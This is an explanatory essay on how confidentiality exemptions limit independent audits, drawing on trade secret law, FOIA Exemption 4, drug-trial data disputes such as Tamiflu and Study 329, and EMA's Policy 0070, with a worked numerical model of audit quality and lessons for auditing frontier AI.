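# Confidentiality exemptions and independent audits in technology regulation, with lessons for evaluating frontier AI

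## How an independent audit works and where secrecy limits it

In an independent audit, people outside a company's control check its product or conduct against a stated claim or standard. Accountants audit company books, laboratories test toys and electrical goods, and outside specialists now examine artificial intelligence systems. An audit regime is the set of rules that determine who audits, what the auditors may see, whom they tell, and what happens as a result of their findings.

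Many regimes contain a confidentiality carve-out, a rule or contract term that exempts some information from duties of access or disclosure. A carve-out can protect a chemical formula, a program's source code or the details of a security hole. It can also keep the auditor from seeing the fault the audit is meant to find, so anyone who drafts a regime has to protect sensitive information without hiding such faults.

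### The parties and the forms an audit takes

An audit usually involves a company, an auditor, a regulator and the public, and each needs different information. The company needs findings specific enough to act on. It also needs a chance to correct factual errors, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts as part of a fair procedure. The auditor needs the evidence itself: the product, the records and often the people who made it. The regulator needs the findings, enough of the evidence to act on them, and some reason to think the auditor is competent. The public, which here includes customers, investors and insurers, needs to know only what the auditor examined, what the auditor concluded and how firmly, and whether anything missing from the published report would change that conclusion.

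The official use of "audit" is narrower than the definition above. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word for a systematic review of records and statements against set requirements, and lists it beside testing and inspection as a way of gathering evidence. In the broad sense, all three are audits when outsiders carry them out, but they differ in what the examiner handles and how widely the result applies.

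An inspector examines a design, an item or an installation, often relying on professional judgement, and the result generally holds only for the items or the batch examined. In certification, a third party formally states that something meets its requirements. The certifier may draw on tests, inspections and reviews of records, and may repeat them to keep the certificate valid. The certificate's value depends on the standard used. If the standard covers only a coffee pot's cord, the certificate gives no assurance about the heating element. In an outside reanalysis, researchers rerun the analysis of a company's own data, such as the results of a drug trial. They don't examine the product itself, so the reliability of their findings depends on whether the data are complete.

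AI evaluation measures what an AI system does and how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues separate it from verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power was used in training. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These systems keep changing after they are examined, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

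### What a company may keep secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which sets out the federal definition, covers all kinds of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, as long as competitors do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and arriving at the same idea independently. Trade secret law by itself therefore gives a company no claim against a tester who buys its product and works out how it functions. However, an auditor who has accepted a duty of confidence can break the law by disclosing a trade secret.

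Confidential business information is commercial information that regulators agree not to release, whether or not it is a trade secret. The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal agencies' records, but its Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone else. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, the federal appeals court in Washington gives "trade secret" a narrower, common-law meaning under this exemption. A document may therefore count as a trade secret in a lawsuit between competitors but only as confidential information under Exemption 4.

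A security exemption is permission to withhold information whose release could help an attacker or harm public safety, regardless of its commercial value. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers already withhold some details for this reason, including their accounts of how someone might use a model in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

Secrecy can enter an audit at three points.

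- **An access limit** restricts what the auditor may see, test or ask. An audit of the hiring-software vendor HireVue covered the documentation of just one of its candidate assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recounts.
- **A publication limit** restricts what the auditor may say in public. The contract for an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, controlled how much of the results the auditors could share.
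- **A release limit** restricts what a regulator may pass on from the information it holds. The US aviation regulator relied on documents about Boeing's 737 MAX when it cleared the grounded aircraft to fly again, and a passengers' group sued to see them, in a case that Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, discuss.

It is debatable how strictly American law limits what agencies can release. The Trade Secrets Act of 1948 appears to make it a crime for federal staff to disclose companies' secrets. But the legal scholar Christopher Morten, in an article reviewed on the law blog Written Description, argues that many agencies have far more power to publish than people commonly believe, because their founding statutes do not forbid it.

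### The case for protecting information

Buccafusco and colleagues illustrate the economic argument for trade secret law with a ride-hailing firm that spends millions of dollars and thousands of hours on a program for matching riders with drivers. An employee could download the program and leave for a competitor. Copyright does not cover methods, and patents do not cover algorithms alone, so without trade secret law the firm has much less reason to build the program. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, adds that secrecy protects what patents cannot, such as knowledge of which approaches failed. Its protection also starts immediately, whereas a patent applicant might wait four years.

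This argument is strong against disclosure to competitors. It is weaker against disclosure to an auditor because, as Buccafusco and colleagues accept, limited disclosure to a judge or an agency is compatible with trade secret protection. But it still has some force. Auditors who work with several AI developers can carry good practice from one to another, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit of auditing but a developer with a lead may see as a leak.

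The security argument for secrecy is that disclosure could harm people outside the company, who have no say in what it discloses. An audit that finds flaws in a highly capable AI model may also show how to misuse it, as *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out, and nobody can withdraw a method of attack once it is published. Giving auditors access is also risky, because a leak from the auditor could expose the model as well as the company's secrets. Some safeguards partly reduce these risks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes interfaces and secure research environments that let auditors study a model's inner workings without receiving a copy. It can also help to delay publication until the company has repaired a flaw, because the details are then much less useful to an attacker. Delay doesn't offer the same protection when the dangerous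 knowledge concerns a weapon.

Confidentiality can also make companies more candid with auditors. An auditor often sees only what the company chooses to show, and a company that expects its most damaging internal documents to become public will show less. Lemley argues more generally that without legal protection, companies would spend more on walls, locks and restrictive contracts, so a law that protects secrets leads them to share more. Existing practice gives this argument some support, since companies routinely open sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers under controlled terms. The case for protecting candour is strongest in a voluntary audit, which the company can refuse, and weaker where a regulator can compel the company to hand over its files.

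### Has trade secrecy become a right to conceal?

In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) argue that trade secrecy, a doctrine about competition, has become a general tool for concealment, which they call "trade seclusion". They collect cases in which companies claimed confidentiality for worker injury records, diversity statistics and environmental compliance. In 2020 the US Treasury refused to name the businesses that had received pandemic loans, saying the names were proprietary. After a public outcry and a lawsuit by news organisations, it agreed to name the recipients of loans above $150,000. Such information has little in common with the formulas, designs and processes in traditional trade secret cases.

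Part of their explanation is that nobody examines a trade secret in advance, whereas a patent office examines a patent before granting it. The owner defines the secret, and the claim stands until a court rejects it, which may take years of expensive litigation. In practice, an auditor with a deadline in six weeks can't get the claim overturned in time.

Levine (2007), in *Secrecy and Unaccountability*, accepts that secrecy has good uses in private commerce but would abandon it altogether where private firms supply public infrastructure, such as voting machines. Lyndon, in *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy*, wants disclosure to be the general rule for health, safety and environmental information, with narrow, time-limited exceptions for new inventions. Lyndon also points out that companies use the same legal language whether they want to keep a legitimate commercial advantage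 or avoid scrutiny. When officials weigh such claims case by case, they tend to favour the side with the more immediate and better-financed interest, which is usually the company.

The defence of trade secret law rests on Lemley's argument that the right is narrow when properly applied. The owner must prove that the information is actually secret, and courts overreach when they skip this step in their zeal to punish a bad actor. On that view, many of the cases Graves and Katyal collected misuse the doctrine and so give no reason to abandon it. Graves and Katyal partly agree, since they say some of the information would fail the legal test. The main dispute is over information that is actually secret but in which the public has a strong interest, such as source code that a government uses to make decisions. A narrow definition does not resolve those cases, and even when information would fail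 the test, the definition helps only people who can afford to go to court.

Buccafusco and colleagues think both sides are right and see that as the problem. The legal tests show that a company values its secret, but not whether the secret is good or bad for anyone else. Charging a fee to claim secrecy would not separate good secrets from bad ones either, because evidence of wrongdoing is worth at least as much to its owner as a legitimate formula. Someone has to examine the secret itself, but agencies that hold the files often lack the resources to analyse them, and releasing them to the public would end the secrecy.

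One way around secrecy is to let a trusted person examine the confidential material. *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposes sealed disclosure to an intermediary to help law enforcement without exposing the secret. An independent auditor can play much the same role if they see enough to judge and are free to tell outsiders enough to act on that judgement.

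### What the limits cost, in numbers

Those conditions match DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality in accounting, the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, ranks this as one of the two most cited definitions.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a serious defect. A full audit finds the defect 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such products, 100 are defective. The auditors find 80 and miss 20, so 920 products receive a clean report and 20 of those are defective. A product with a clean report therefore has a 20 in 920, or 2.2%, chance of being defective.

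If an access limit cuts detection to 30%, the auditors miss 70 defects, and the chance that a defect exists despite a clean report rises to 70 in 970, or 7.2%. If the auditors instead see everything but the company can remove half the findings without readers knowing, 40 of the 80 findings disappear and the affected reports look clean. The chance is then 60 in 960, or 6.3%. With both limits it is 85 in 985, or 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% that a reader would assume with no audit.

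| Terms of the audit | Defects found, of 100 | Clean reports, of 1,000 | Defective products among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, full publication | 80 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| Access limit | 30 | 970 | 70 (7.2%) |
| Half the findings struck unseen | 80 | 960 | 60 (6.3%) |
| Both limits | 30 | 985 | 85 (8.6%) |
| Half struck, with a truthful redaction statement | 80 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) |
| Both limits, with a truthful redaction statement | 30 | 970 | 70 (7.2%) |

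If *p* is the initial chance of a defect and *q* is the detection rate multiplied by the share of findings that reach the public, the chance that a defect exists despite a clean report is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). For a given *p*, a weak audit published in full and a strong audit heavily redacted leave the same chance of a defect if they have the same *q*.

The last two rows add a simple remedy, a redaction statement, in which the auditor publicly says whether passages removed from the report before release mattered to its conclusions. When the company removes half the findings, 40 reports lose a finding of a serious defect. If each of these reports must carry a truthful statement that the missing passage mattered, readers no longer mistake them for clean ones. That leaves 920 clean reports, 20 of them on defective products, and returns the share to 2.2%. Readers of the other 40 learn that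 something is seriously wrong but not what, so the company keeps its technical details private. The statement does not help with limits on access, because auditors cannot vouch for what they never saw. Where both limits apply, it lowers the share only from 8.6% to 7.2%.

The example favours the company by assuming that it strikes findings at random. A company free to strike every damaging finding would leave readers at 10%. The example also shows how the candour argument could be right. Striking half the findings of a full audit gives the public the same protection as publishing everything from an audit that catches 40% of defects. If a promise of full publication made companies so guarded that detection fell below 40%, the public would be better off with the edited reports. Whether companies react that strongly is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between industries.

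### A test for secrecy's share of the blame

A low detection rate does not prove that secrecy caused it, because an auditor with complete access and a tiny budget will also miss problems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats access to an AI system, data and computing power as resources that vary together, and measures how audits perform as each changes.

The test for any failed audit is therefore whether it would have caught the problem if the secrecy terms had been different and everything else, including the auditor, budget, standard, pay and penalties, had stayed the same. A problem counts as caught only if the finding reached someone able to act on it, since a defect described in a sealed report can go on doing harm.

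Publishing the withheld material would have helped when it contained the warning and a capable person was ready to read it. It probably would not have helped when the company gave everyone the same false records, when the auditor ignored problems to keep a client, or when the standard never covered the part that failed. Some cases are mixed. If a regulator already had the finding and did nothing, publication might have forced it to act, but the first failure was in enforcement.

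## Defining what counts as confidential: drug trial data

A company that tests a drug writes up each trial in a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages. The report contains the trial's plan, its statistical methods, the results for each outcome and lists of each patient's side effects. It may also describe how the company made the tablets. Doctors usually see only a journal article of about ten pages. The company gives the full report to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but whether anyone else can check it depends largely on how the law defines confidential information.

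### Three tests applied to one document

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets outright. Other commercial information must be "confidential" to qualify, and for 45 years many courts defined that term using the test in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Under that test, information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

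At first the test did little to make drug files public, because the FDA classed their contents as trade secrets. The agency had borrowed a definition from private lawsuits that covered any compilation of information giving a business an advantage over competitors who lacked it, which could include an unpublished table of side effects. The consumer group Public Citizen challenged this definition after requesting records in 1979 on lenses implanted in cataract patients, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), the D.C. Circuit noted that the government's lawyer could not name any commercial information that the definition would exclude.

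The court adopted a narrower definition of a trade secret under Exemption 4. A trade secret is now a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that someone uses to make a product, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. Reports of adverse reactions don't meet this definition, but Public Citizen gained little from the ruling because the court still let the FDA withhold most of the documents and sent seven back to the trial judge. The information was commercial because the manufacturers needed the reports to win approval, and they had evidence that rivals could exploit their costly research for free. The court also held that competitive harm must come from rivals using the information, not from embarrassment or unhappy customers.

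The Supreme Court abandoned the harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, wanted to know how much each shop took in food stamps, and a trial judge ordered release because the competitive harm would be real but not substantial. Six justices reversed that order, reasoning that competitive harm appears nowhere in the statute. They held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They left open whether the assurance is essential.

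The table applies these tests to three kinds of passage in a clinical study report.

| Passage | FDA's definition before 1983 | 1983 definition with the *National Parks* test | 1983 definition with the *Argus Leader* test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret manufacturing steps | Trade secret | Trade secret | Trade secret |
| Results that a rival could use to win approval | Trade secret | Confidential if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm | Confidential if the company keeps them private under an assurance of privacy |
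| Side-effect figures that would only embarrass the company | Trade secret | Not confidential on grounds of competitive harm | Confidential if the company keeps them private under an assurance of privacy |

The last row matters most for safety. Under the 2019 test, a company's habit of hiding bad results helps establish that they are confidential. Varadarajan (2021) places the decision in a wider trend of courts moving from strict definitions of a secret to looking at how the firm treats the information. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic interests. Embarrassment would not have been enough, according to the Justice Department's summary of the opinions, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*.

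Congress had already limited the exemption in 2016, when it barred agencies from withholding a record unless they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York interpreted this as harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, which partly restores the old question of whether disclosure would harm the submitter. The journalist Charles Seife had requested trial records for a muscular dystrophy drug, but he still lost because the court accepted that competitors could use them.

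Companies seldom have to prove any of this in advance. Steinzor and Shudtz (2007), in *Sequestered Science*, found that US drug law did not require companies to justify marking a submission confidential. The label could also keep information from other parts of government. The FDA withheld data from the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, because that agency published the basis for its coverage decisions.

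### Does publishing trial data take a company's property?

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, used this rule to challenge a 1978 law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish companies' safety data and use one firm's data to assess another's application.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what the government had promised when it received the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so publishing that data could require compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even for data from the protected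 years, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block publication.

A regulator that announces its disclosure terms before companies submit their data therefore has a strong answer to the takings objection, but one that promises secrecy and later discloses the data may have to pay compensation. The ruling does not remove the worry that rivals will profit from research they did not fund. The pesticide law separately dealt with part of that problem by giving companies ten years' exclusive use of data on new active ingredients and requiring rivals to offer compensation for relying on certain other studies. Outsiders could then check a study without competitors being free to use it to win approval.

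According to Steinzor and Shudtz, the law opened the methods and results of pesticide tests to the public but still let companies hide the identity of "inert" ingredients, which can make up 50% to 99% of a product and may themselves be toxic.

### Tamiflu: four years to obtain the reports

Oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, shortens influenza. Governments stockpiled it for a pandemic partly because they believed it also prevented serious complications. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 article in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* by Kaiser and colleagues that pooled ten Roche trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.7% of those who took the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo, a reduction of 59%. Researchers had published only two of the ten trials in full.

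Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on this analysis in 2006. Three years later a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that outsiders could not check the eight unpublished trials. Cochrane's reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked the article's authors for the data, and eventually asked Roche. The company offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from even mentioning the agreement, and they refused.

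Roche then sent extracts, and the European Medicines Agency supplied parts of more reports in 2011. After a public campaign by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Roche released full reports on 77 trials in 2013, with some redactions.

Jefferson and colleagues published their new review in 2014, using 20 oseltamivir trials. The drug shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It made no significant difference to hospital admissions. The estimated reduction was 0.15 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.91 points to an increase of 0.78. One extra adult had nausea for every 28 treated, and one extra vomited for every 22. When healthy people took the drug to prevent influenza, there was about one extra psychiatric event for every 94 of them.

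The full reports also changed how the reviewers read the claims about pneumonia. Many trials had counted cases that patients reported themselves, with no X-ray or other confirmation. The drug seemed to prevent pneumonia across all the trials combined, but the effect disappeared in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. A reader of the 2003 article could not have made that comparison.

A 2015 reanalysis in the *Lancet* by Dobson, Whitley, Pocock and Monto was more favorable to the drug. It used Roche's records of 4,328 adults in nine trials and was funded by a foundation that Roche supported. Among patients with confirmed influenza, symptoms ended 25.2 hours sooner with the drug, and 0.6% of treated patients went to hospital, compared with 1.7% on placebo. The reanalysis confirmed that the drug increased nausea and vomiting but found no increase in psychiatric events.

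Much of the disagreement is about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues based their main results on infected patients because an influenza drug should help only them. Jefferson's team counted everyone treated, since doctors often prescribe the drug without a test. They also suspected that the drug suppresses antibodies, which would make fewer treated patients test positive, so the infected patients in the two groups would no longer be comparable. When Dobson and colleagues counted everyone, the benefit fell to 17.8 hours, almost the same as Cochrane's figure.

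The dispute about admissions is harder to settle, because the *Lancet* result was based on 31 patients who went to hospital. Hanula and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023, pooled 15 trials with more than 6,000 infected outpatients and found no significant reduction in admissions.

By then governments had spent heavily on antiviral drugs. Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013, according to its National Audit Office, and the United States spent more than $1.3 billion on its antiviral stockpile.

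If Roche had published its trial reports in 2003, capable readers could have tested the hospital claim before most of the buying. Secrecy is therefore mostly to blame for how long that claim went unchecked. It is less to blame for the spending, and its share there is harder to estimate. The FDA had the trial data, and officials could already read on Tamiflu's US label that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Facing a possible pandemic with no vaccine ready, they might have bought it even if the reports had been public.

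### Study 329: a misleading article and a fuller record

Fuller records also changed the assessment of paroxetine, an antidepressant. In 2001 Keller and colleagues reported that it was effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents, based on Study 329, a trial with 275 patients. Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial in the *BMJ* in 2015 and found paroxetine no better than placebo on the outcomes specified in the trial's plan. They counted 11 cases of suicidal or self-injuring behaviour among the 93 patients on the drug, while the original article had reported five.

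The study report alone was not enough for this, so Le Noury and colleagues also used the forms that trial staff had filled in for each patient. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and the manufacturer, GSK, let the researchers read them through a remote screen. They reviewed the forms for about a third of the patients and found side effects that were missing from the study report's tables.

The original fault in this case was misreporting, and secrecy hid it. Readers with the trial's plan and full results in 2001 could have seen that the article emphasised different outcomes from those planned. But releasing the study report did little by itself. GSK posted it online after a lawsuit by New York's attorney general in 2004, and the full reanalysis came 11 years later, once a team had the time, the skill and access to the patient forms.

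### Why the names in a factory report matter

Drug regulators also inspect factories, where inspectors usually see the fault for themselves and the dispute is over what the agency may disclose. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets for Public Good* (Morten, 2022) describes an early case. In 1941, FDA inspectors found that the Winthrop Chemical Company had contaminated sulfathiazole, a popular antibacterial drug, with a sedative. Winthrop had placed the tablet machines for the two drugs side by side, which made it easy for workers to mix them up. The company wanted to fix the problem quietly, but the FDA chose to make it public.

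The FDA issued a press release instead. It disclosed the deaths and injuries known so far, the company's failure to notify the agency, and the company's earlier claim to customers that the tablets merely had trouble disintegrating. The agency also publicized the factory's faulty practices. Winthrop replaced many of its executives, and the FDA wrote the first manufacturing controls for the whole industry. The agency never faced legal liability for the disclosure.

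According to the FDA's histories, the tablets killed or injured nearly 300 people. Publicity came too late for the first victims, but it could still warn anyone who had the tablets at home, which quietly repairing the factory would not have done.

The FDA later became much more cautious about disclosure. In October 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the agency had for decades blacked out the names of generic drugs in its reports on foreign factories with safety and quality violations. At a plant in western India, inspectors found spore-forming organisms in the area where sterile drugs were made. The public could read about the contamination but not learn which medicines the plant made.

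The FDA told ProPublica that federal law on confidential commercial information required the redactions unless the company had already published the details or agreed to release them. A former FDA manager said that a drug's name beside a detailed account of its production line could reveal how the company makes it, so leaving the name in would mean removing more of what the inspectors saw. Janet Woodcock, who led drug safety at the FDA for many years, disagreed, saying that inspectors typically write about mould in a dryer or a badly run test, not recipes. Legal experts told ProPublica that the agency should have decided case by case.

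The tests for Exemption 4 help explain the dispute. A drug's name is not a manufacturing process, so by itself it fails the 1983 definition of a trade secret. Sales lost because customers dislike dirty factories would not have counted as competitive harm under *National Parks*. A company has a better argument for confidentiality under *Argus Leader*, since it may customarily keep private which plant makes which product.

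Plant names matter because a drug company may own several factories with very different records, and the label on a pill bottle often names neither the factory nor the true manufacturer. The FDA knows where every approved drug is made, but it published one list of factory addresses without drugs and another of drugs without addresses. In 2024, ProPublica sued for a list matching drugs to factories. The agency handed over much of it but withheld more than 6,000 addresses, saying the identities of contract manufacturers were confidential. *How We Created a Tool* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the newsroom built a public tool that links generic drugs to their factories.

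Hospitals also need this information when supplies are at risk. As Hurricane Maria approached Puerto Rico in 2017, Erin Fox, a hospital pharmacist in Utah, tried to find out which drugs were made there so that the hospital could look for other suppliers. The FDA refused to release a list, citing confidentiality. About 40 drugs turned out to be at risk of shortage.

The FDA's failure to stop bad factories from selling drugs was mostly one of enforcement, not secrecy, because its inspectors had found the faults. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Cenziper, Rose et al., 2025) reported that over a dozen years the agency gave exemptions to at least 22 foreign factories that had broken critical standards. The redactions made the failure worse by leaving doctors, pharmacists and hospital buyers unable to act on their own. Woodcock doubts that members of the public can interpret an inspection report.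 That may be true of most patients, but a hospital that buys drugs in bulk has pharmacists who can.

The practice had apparently not changed by late 2026. In October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) set out the agency's disclosure plans. These covered inspection records, among other subjects, according to *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026). A month later, *We Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made* (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026) still described the FDA as removing drug names. The agency also appeared to have paused its release of rejection letters for new drugs, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

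Later in November the FDA said it would test more medicines, buying them from pharmacies and wholesalers and posting the results online. It did not say how many drugs it would test or how often (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). If the posted results name the products, buyers can avoid a bad drug without knowing which factory made it.

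## Deciding who rules on a secrecy claim: how drug regulators opened their files

Someone has to apply a law's definition of confidential information to particular pages. The simplest arrangement is to let the company mark what is secret and accept its label unless someone challenges it. The company knows its business best, but it gains from every doubtful claim and loses almost nothing by making one. A regulator that rules on each claim has less reason to exaggerate, but it needs staff to read the files, and companies can better afford to sue over a release than readers can over a refusal. An outside body such as a court or an ombudsman can correct the company or the regulator, but only in the cases that reach it, and often years later.

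A regime also has to decide who has the burden of proof when the evidence is weak, and what happens to a disputed passage until the dispute is resolved. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for sale across the European Union, changed its approach to most of these questions within a decade.

### A refusal, and an inspection of the files

In June 2007, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark asked EMA for the reports and protocols of trials of two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They wanted to analyse the trials independently because they believed published accounts of drug trials were often biased. EMA refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies and can recommend a remedy but not order one.

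EMA argued that rivals could use the reports to develop similar drugs, according to the European Ombudsman's November 2010 decision closing the case. The agency also objected to the work involved, since the papers on one drug ran to about 500 volumes. It expected the researchers to prove that an overriding public interest required disclosure. They answered that they could not show the reports would save lives until they had seen them.

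The Ombudsman's staff inspected the files in October 2009. By then the researchers had narrowed their request to the late-stage, placebo-controlled trials, which filled 33 volumes for orlistat. The inspectors found nothing about the drugs' composition, manufacture or marketing strategies. The reports identified patients only by numbers, which outsiders could not link to names. The Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended release, and EMA agreed in August 2010. The researchers received almost 130,000 pages in February 2011 (*Drug regulator accused of harming patients with secrecy*, The Independent).

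By then rimonabant had been off the market for more than two years. In June 2007 the same researchers had asked the Danish Medicines Agency for reports on another anti-obesity drug. That agency granted access to 56 study reports within a year, and the Danish health ministry upheld the decision when the company objected. EMA's long delay therefore had more to do with its attitude than with the nature of the documents.

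### From requests to routine publication

EMA adopted a more open policy in November 2010 and began releasing trial reports on request. AbbVie sued to block the release of reports on Humira, a widely sold anti-inflammatory drug, and InterMune sued to block the release of its file on a drug for lung disease. Rival drug companies had made both requests. In 2013 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, blocked release until it could decide the cases, but the Court of Justice set those orders aside later that year.

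AbbVie then settled with EMA over what to redact. Such a settlement can satisfy both parties while leaving out readers, whom neither side represents. The Ombudsman's office, by then led by Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry on its own initiative and sent EMA 76 questions about the redactions. EMA backed down in January 2015, BioWorld reported in *EMA in major climbdown on data transparency*.

In October 2014, EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes trial reports without waiting for a request. It had earlier planned to let researchers read the reports only on a screen. BioWorld's *Critics hit out at EMA on data transparency U-turn* describes this retreat from the agency's own draft. The final policy lets registered users download the reports for non-commercial research.

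The policy covers study reports, trial plans and statistical methods, including those for withdrawn applications. It does not cover individual patient records, so a reanalysis like that of Study 329, which depended on such records, would still need the company's cooperation.

### One redaction, step by step

Suppose a report on an arthritis drug mentions the company's plan to test it against a skin disease, and the company wants to hide that plan. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* allows 84 days between the company's proposal and publication.

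On day 0 the company submits the report with the passage highlighted but still legible, and marked "CCI" for commercially confidential information. In a justification table, it lists the page, the exact words and the reason for removing them. The company must describe the skin-disease programme, explain how these words reveal it, and show how their release would damage a legitimate economic interest. A general statement about commercial harm is not enough. The company must also confirm that it has searched public sources and not found the information there.

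EMA checks by day 10 that the table is complete, and then assesses the reasons. It may ask for clarification once, and if the company does not answer within about a week, EMA rejects the redaction. By day 47 the agency accepts the proposal, accepts part of it or rejects it. A rejection carries one of five codes:

- the information is already public;
- it is common knowledge in the field;
- the public has an interest in it;
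- the justification is insufficient;
- the justification is irrelevant to the passage.

Side effects, trial outcomes and statistical methods normally fall under the public-interest code. EMA considers it insufficient, for example, to argue that readers might form "a misleading image of the safety profile of the product". Under the US *Argus Leader* test, by contrast, unflattering safety data could qualify as confidential.

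If EMA accepts the redaction, the company sends a final version by day 74 and EMA publishes it by day 84. Readers see a black box with a red "CCI" label, so they know that something is missing and why. Each page also has a watermark prohibiting use of the document to support an application to sell a medicine.

A company that disagrees with the ruling can ask the General Court to annul it and to suspend it in the meantime. While the request for suspension is pending, EMA publishes the report with the disputed passages blacked out, so the company can delay the release of only those passages. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) confirms that EMA does not publish its rulings on redactions. Readers are therefore worse placed than the company to object, because they cannot see the argument that persuaded EMA to allow a redaction.

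### What companies claimed and what EMA accepted

The table combines figures from EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) with later figures on Covid-19 products from *Transparency*, a presentation by an EMA official (Quigley, 2023).

| | Published | With a commercial claim | With a claim accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, first year | 54 | 28 | 19 |
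| Documents, first year | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |
| Covid-19 applications, 2022 | 46 | 7 | 3 |

In the first year companies made 454 claims, and EMA accepted 109 of them, or 24%. The accepted redactions affected 134 pages out of 1.3 million. They mostly concerned the exact quantities of ingredients, the details of laboratory methods and plans for future products. EMA rejected 216 of the other 345 claims because companies had not justified them sufficiently, and 172 because the information was already public. Some rejections had more than one reason.

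These figures show that companies claimed far more than they could defend, but they don't show how much of it was secret, because a poorly argued claim may still concern a real secret. Companies can also avoid the process by leaving confidential details out of their study reports. A senior official at the drug company Janssen advised doing this, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. If companies follow that advice, the number of black boxes understates what readers cannot see.

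Companies removed much more on grounds of patient privacy. In 27 of the 54 applications they blacked out every case narrative, the account of what happened to an individual patient. In 11 they removed patients' adverse reactions throughout the study reports. EMA had told companies not to routinely black out whole narratives, but it only comments on a company's method of protecting privacy and doesn't formally approve it, so it had less control over these redactions than over those made for commercial secrecy. Some of the privacy redactions were probably justified, since patients with rare diseases are easier to identify, and seven of the nine applications for such diseases had their narratives removed in full. But a regulator that sets a strict test for commercial secrets will probably need one for privacy too.

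### Delay, suspension and restart

EMA had promised to publish within 60 days of a drug's approval but lacked the staff. The first reports appeared in October 2016, about 13 months after the earliest of the scientific opinions they supported. Companies' mistakes added to the work. In the first year, 14 of the 54 applications failed the initial check, and 19 had faults in the version meant to be final.

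In 2018 the agency suspended most publication while preparing for its Brexit move from London to Amsterdam. It later published files on Covid-19 products. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, wider publication restarted in September 2023, initially only for medicines with new active substances. Since May 2025 the policy has again covered all new applications and major new uses of existing drugs, except for generics and similar copies. The agency now aims to publish files 120 days after the scientific committee's opinion.

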